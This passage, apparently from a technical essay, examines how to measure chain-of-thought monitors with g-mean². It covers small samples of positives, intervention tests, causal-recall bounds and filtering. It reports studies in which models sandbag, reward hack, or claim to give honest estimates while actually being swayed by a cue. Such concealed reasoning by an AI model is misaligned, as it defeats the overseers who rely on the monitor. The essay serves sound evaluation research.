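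(1 − TPR) / (n₊·TPR) + (1 − TNR) / (n₋·TNR),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. The table applies this to the example monitor (TPR 0.80, TNR 0.90, g-mean² 0.72) on 1,000 transcripts.

| Prevalence | Positives | 95% range for g-mean² | Share of the variance due to positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900 | 0.67–0.77 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.68–0.76 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.65–0.80 | 95% |
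| 0.01 | 10 | 0.53–0.98 | over 99% |

When misbehaviour is rare, collecting more clean transcripts hardly helps. At a prevalence of 0.1, doubling the negatives to 1,800 leaves the range at 0.65–0.80, but doubling the positives to 200 narrows it to 0.67–0.77. Measuring a TPR of 0.80 to within 5 points takes about 250 positives. If the system misbehaves in 1% of transcripts, finding that many requires labelling about 25,000.

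The formula fails at the extremes. If a monitor catches 10 out of 10 cases, the first term is zero, as though the TPR were known exactly, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.72 to 1. Bootstrapping (recalculating the score on many random resamples of the data) has the same flaw, because every resample of ten caught cases contains only caught cases.

The formula also assumes that the transcripts are independent. Ten responses to one question usually resemble each other more than responses to ten different questions do, so they provide less information than ten independent responses would. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* allows for this by bootstrapping over questions.

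### No positives, or added ones

With no positives, TPR is zero divided by zero, so the g-mean is undefined. F1 is 0 if the monitor raises any false alarm, but that 0 only reflects the absence of positives and doesn't measure how well the monitor detects misbehaviour.

Undefined scores can distort an average without anyone noticing. Suppose a monitor's g-mean² is 0.80 for reward hacking and 0.40 for sandbagging, whichever model it monitors. A model that does both averages 0.60, but one that only reward hacks has no sandbagging score, so it averages 0.80 and looks more monitorable.

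Researchers can get more positives by provoking misbehaviour or by collecting it from other models. Suppose they add 90 positives to a test set of 10 positives and 990 negatives. The example monitor's expected g-mean² stays at 0.72, and its range narrows from 0.53–0.98 to 0.65–0.80. Its F1 rises from 0.14 to 0.57, although the monitor is the same. So adding positives improves the estimate of g-mean if the new cases are about as hard to catch as the old ones, but it also makes F1 depend on a prevalence that the researchers chose.

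Collot and colleagues say that a labelled set should ideally have balanced classes, so that both TPR and TNR can be measured precisely. They warn that upsampling, or giving the rare class more than its natural share, introduces artificial shifts in the data. Copying the existing positives also makes the estimated error too small, because ten copies of 10 cases enter the variance formula as 100 positives but contain no new information.

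The shortage of confirmed misbehaviour will probably get worse. OpenAI notes as a limitation of its tests that models may misbehave less often in controlled settings as alignment improves, leaving less to measure. Its "neutral" tests, where the model does nothing wrong and the monitor looks for some harmless property of its reasoning, would still work, but OpenAI says it is an open question how well they predict real-world failures.

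### Intervention tests

Researchers can use the intervention tests described earlier instead of waiting for misbehaviour. They run the model many times on the same problem in two arms. The control arm uses the ordinary prompt, and the intervention arm adds a cue, such as a hint towards a certain answer.

Since nobody can label a single cued answer as caused by the cue, the score uses rates. Let p₀ be the share of cued answers in the control arm and p₁ the share in the intervention arm. The total effect of the cue is p₁ − p₀, and the attributable share is

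q = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

the smallest share of the cued answers in the intervention arm that the cue could have caused. If the flag rate is the share of those answers that the monitor flags, then

TPR_mc = min(1, flag rate / q)

g-mean² = TPR_mc × √(TNR_control × TNR_intervention).

"mc" stands for "minimal criterion", because q is the least that a useful monitor should flag. One TNR is for control responses, and the other is for responses where the cue was present but the model gave a different answer.

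In the earlier example, 60% of answers are cued answers with the cue and 20% without it, so the total effect is 0.40 and q is two thirds. If the monitor flags half of the cued answers, TPR_mc is 0.50/0.67 = 0.75. With TNRs of 0.95 in the control arm and 0.90 in the intervention arm, g-mean² is 0.75 × √(0.95 × 0.90) = 0.69.

Without the division by q, a monitor that flagged exactly the answers the cue had caused could get a TPR of only 0.67, because the cue did not cause the other third of the cued answers. But dividing by q can overstate the monitor's TPR. Out of 100 responses with the cue, 60 give the cued answer, the cue caused at least 40 of those, and the monitor flags 30. TPR_mc counts all 30 flags as correct, giving 30/40. In the worst case, 20 of the flags are on answers that would have been the same without the cue, so only 10 are correct and the TPR is 10/40.

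*Learning to Be Monitored* proves that these two cases are the limits. It defines causal recall as the monitor's detection rate on answers that would not have occurred without the cue. TPR_mc is the upper bound on causal recall, and the lower bound is

max(0, (flag rate + q − 1) / q).

In the example, causal recall could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and even unlimited data would not narrow that range. The bounds meet only if the model never gives the cued answer without the cue, which makes q equal to 1. OpenAI derived equivalent bounds in an October 2026 research note, according to *Learning to Be Monitored*.

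### Rates of behaviour return through q

q depends on how often the model shows the behaviour, which G-mean was supposed to leave out. Suppose the monitor always flags 60% of the answers that the cue caused and 30% of the cued answers that the model would have given anyway. The model gives the cued answer 20% of the time without the cue, and the cue never makes it switch away from that answer. Only the strength of the cue changes in this table.

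| Cued answers with the cue | q | Flag rate | TPR_mc | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The monitor detects 60% of the caused answers in every row, yet TPR_mc falls from 1.00 to 0.68 as the cue gets stronger. TPR_mc is above 0.60 because it also counts flags on answers that the model would have given anyway. These flags are false alarms, but they lower neither TNR, because the intervention TNR covers only responses with a different answer. If the monitor never flagged such answers, TPR_mc would be 0.60 in every row.

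A model that rarely follows cues can therefore look more monitorable than one that often does. This could matter in *Value Leakage*, which asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. It also told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would send one to a bad cause. The threshold was each model's usual answer, so half of the estimates would fall on the good side if the donations weren't mentioned.

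Claude Opus 4.8 landed on the good side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. That makes q roughly 0.44 for Claude and 0.14 for GPT-5.6. A monitor gets full marks for TPR if it flags 14% of GPT-5.6's good-side estimates, but it has to flag 44% of Claude's. (These are overall figures, whereas the paper calculates q for each question.)

Recent GPT, Gemini and Qwen models scored highest on monitorability in this test, and recent Claude and Kimi models lowest. The low bar may explain part of the gap between GPT and Claude. It can't explain the gap between Gemini and Claude, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as biased as Claude Opus 4.8. *Value Leakage* also gives separate evidence for expecting this gap. Gemini often admitted in its reasoning that it was aiming for the good cause, while Claude often claimed to be giving an honest estimate.

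The paper also argues that q underestimates the share of influenced responses. If 10 of 100 estimates land on the bad side, the note presumably didn't influence those. Uninfluenced estimates split evenly, so about 10 of the 90 on the good side were uninfluenced too, and the note influenced the other 80. The total effect counts only the 40 that changed sides, because the other 40 would have landed on the good side by chance. The monitor's prompt asked whether the note had influenced the estimate, so 80 seems the fairer standard, and using it would double the flag rate needed for full marks.

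### Effects that were only noise

The two arms are also small samples, so a cue that does nothing will often seem to have an effect. OpenAI's original rule kept every problem where the measured total effect was above zero. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues reported that this rule lets in many problems with no real effect, because noise puts about half of their estimates above zero.

If the model's true rate of the behaviour on a problem is 20% in both arms, 30 samples per arm could easily give 24% with the cue and 16% without it. Then q is a third, and the formula requires the monitor to flag a third of responses that the cue never influenced. A good monitor scores 0 because it flags none of them.

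This seems to have caused the misleading drop in OpenAI's sandbagging test, mentioned earlier. Suppose the prompt gets a model to sandbag on 40 of 100 problems early in training and on only 5 later, and g-mean² is 0.80 on every problem where it sandbags. If 44% of the other problems pass by chance and score 0, the average falls from 0.48 to 0.09, even though the model's reasoning is as readable as before and the monitor is as good. Averaging over only the problems with a real effect would give 0.80 both times.

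Guan and colleagues found several signs of this in the real data. As the score dropped, the average effect over the problems that passed also fell towards zero. They read samples from before and after the drop. Late in training, many of the wrong answers were on problems with small effects, and often they weren't the wrong answer the prompt had hinted at.

Keeping a problem only if its effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance, removes most of the noise but exaggerates the effects that remain. In the example with 20% in both arms, an ineffective cue can pass only if chance produces a difference of about 20 points. Calculating q from the same lucky samples makes it too high, which makes TPR_mc too low.

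The new method therefore uses different samples for the two steps:

1. It randomly splits the 30 samples in each arm into 18 (60%) and 12 (40%).
2. It keeps the problem if the effect in the 18 is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero.
3. It calculates g-mean² from the other 12, provided that they also show a positive effect.
4. It averages the scores of the problems that remain.

Luck in the first 18 samples has no influence on the other 12. The second condition brings back a little of the bias, because it discards ineffective cues that happen to look ineffective the second time, but few ineffective cues reach that step. With a 20% rate in both arms, about 1% of ineffective cues would pass both steps, compared with 44% under the old rule.

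Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging problems are eligible from about step 600 of the training run, so OpenAI no longer reports a score for those steps. The drop in the score was an artefact, but this shows only that the model's sandbagging had become too rare to measure, not that it stayed easy to detect.

Stricter filtering also rejects some cues that work. A cue that raises the rate from 20% to 60% would pass the first step only about three quarters of the time, and one that raises it from 20% to 30% would pass about one time in eight. The score therefore mostly describes strong cues, and each surviving problem contributes only 12 samples per arm. Different problems also survive for different models, so two models' scores on the same test may come from different questions. To address this, *Learning to Be Monitored* compares a model before and after training using only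 problems that are eligible for both versions. Eligibility requires the behaviour to be more common with the cue than without it. With eight samples per arm, that condition alone would let some ineffective cues through.

OpenAI has two minimums for publishing a score. In intervention tests, at least 10% of the problems must have a positive measured effect, and other tests need at least 3 positives. These minimums exclude the worst cases, but they are low. If a monitor catches 2 out of 3 positives, the confidence interval for its TPR runs from 0.21 to 0.94. The 10% minimum requires 100 problems in a test with 1,000, but only 5 in a test with 50.

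The original study used the old rule, but the released code and the results OpenAI added to older system cards use the new filter, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

### How later papers handle missing rates

Papers that use g-mean² differ in how they estimate TPR and in what they do when a rate is missing or unreliable. The last column gives the score each method would produce for the worked example.

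| Paper | TPR | Missing or unreliable rates | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* | TPR_mc | Counts a missing TNR as 1; gives no score if no question is eligible | 0.69 |
| *Value Leakage* | TPR_mc | Excludes prompts where the cue had no effect | 0.69 |
| *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* | Flag rate, without dividing by q | Gives no score where the TNR came from only 15 runs | 0.46 |
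| *Learning to Be Monitored* | Both bounds, with only the intervention TNR | Excludes problems where the behaviour wasn't more common with the cue | 0.68 and 0.23 |

The same monitor could therefore score anywhere from 0.23 to 0.69. The lowest and highest figures are both valid, but they measure different things about the same data.

Counting a missing TNR as 1 favours the monitor. If a cue changes every answer, the intervention arm has no negatives, so its TNR is missing. With a control TNR of 0.81, the formula then multiplies TPR_mc by √(0.81 × 1), or 0.90. Using only the control TNR would multiply it by 0.81.

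*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reports precision instead of g-mean², and it prints a question mark when a class has fewer than three predictions. This is good practice for any score, because readers can't mistake a question mark for a measurement.

The efficient-reasoning paper shows why the parts of the score matter. It trained models to reason in fewer words and tested whether monitors could still spot the influence of misleading cues in medical questions. One cue said that most colleagues believed a certain wrong answer, and another said that doctors most often diagnosed it. For Qwen3-4B, g-mean² fell from 0.87 to 0.62 under the tightest length limit.

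The paper reports the total effect of each cue separately, and these effects had grown by 0.10 and 0.04. A larger effect usually means a larger q, which lowers TPR_mc even if the flag rate stays the same, so part of the fall could come from the model following the cues more often. But some influence had also become harder to see, because among responses that gave the cued answer, the share that presented the cue as mere confirmation of a clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%.

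Publishing both bounds can also change a conclusion. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, one training method raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on logic problems with answer cues by 12 points with the upper bound but lowered it by 6 points with the lower bound, so these figures don't show whether detection improved.

The overall results are more consistent. The paper tested three training methods on three models with three monitors. The average score rose in all 27 combinations when calculated with the upper bound, and in 26 when calculated with the lower bound.

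If the ranges before and after training overlap, the true value may not have risen even when both bounds did. For Mistral Small 3.2, with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, reinforcement learning moved the range from 37–46 to 62–76 on a 100-point scale. These ranges don't overlap, so the product of causal recall and TNR must have risen, sampling error aside. For Qwen3.5-9B with the same monitor, on-policy self-distillation (training a model on its own responses with guidance from a better-informed copy) moved the range only from 68–74 to 70–74, so the true value may have stayed the same or fallen slightly.

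### What a report should contain

A single g-mean² is not enough for readers to judge any of these problems. A report on a monitor should include:

- the numbers of positives and negatives, with a note of any positives that the researchers provoked or added;
- TPR and every TNR, each with a confidence interval, and whether the combined score is g-mean or its square;
- how the researchers chose the negatives, and the precision to expect at the prevalence in real use;
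- for intervention tests, the rate of the behaviour in each arm, the flag rate and q, so that readers can calculate both bounds on causal recall;
- how many problems passed the filter, what the filter was, and whether the models under comparison share the same problems;
- what happened to undefined rates, with a blank or a question mark in place of a score that rests on too few cases.

For the worked example, this would mean reporting cued-answer rates of 20% and 60%, a flag rate of 0.50, TNRs of 0.95 and 0.90, and the number of responses used to estimate each. Readers could then calculate both the 0.69 and the 0.46 they would get without dividing by q.
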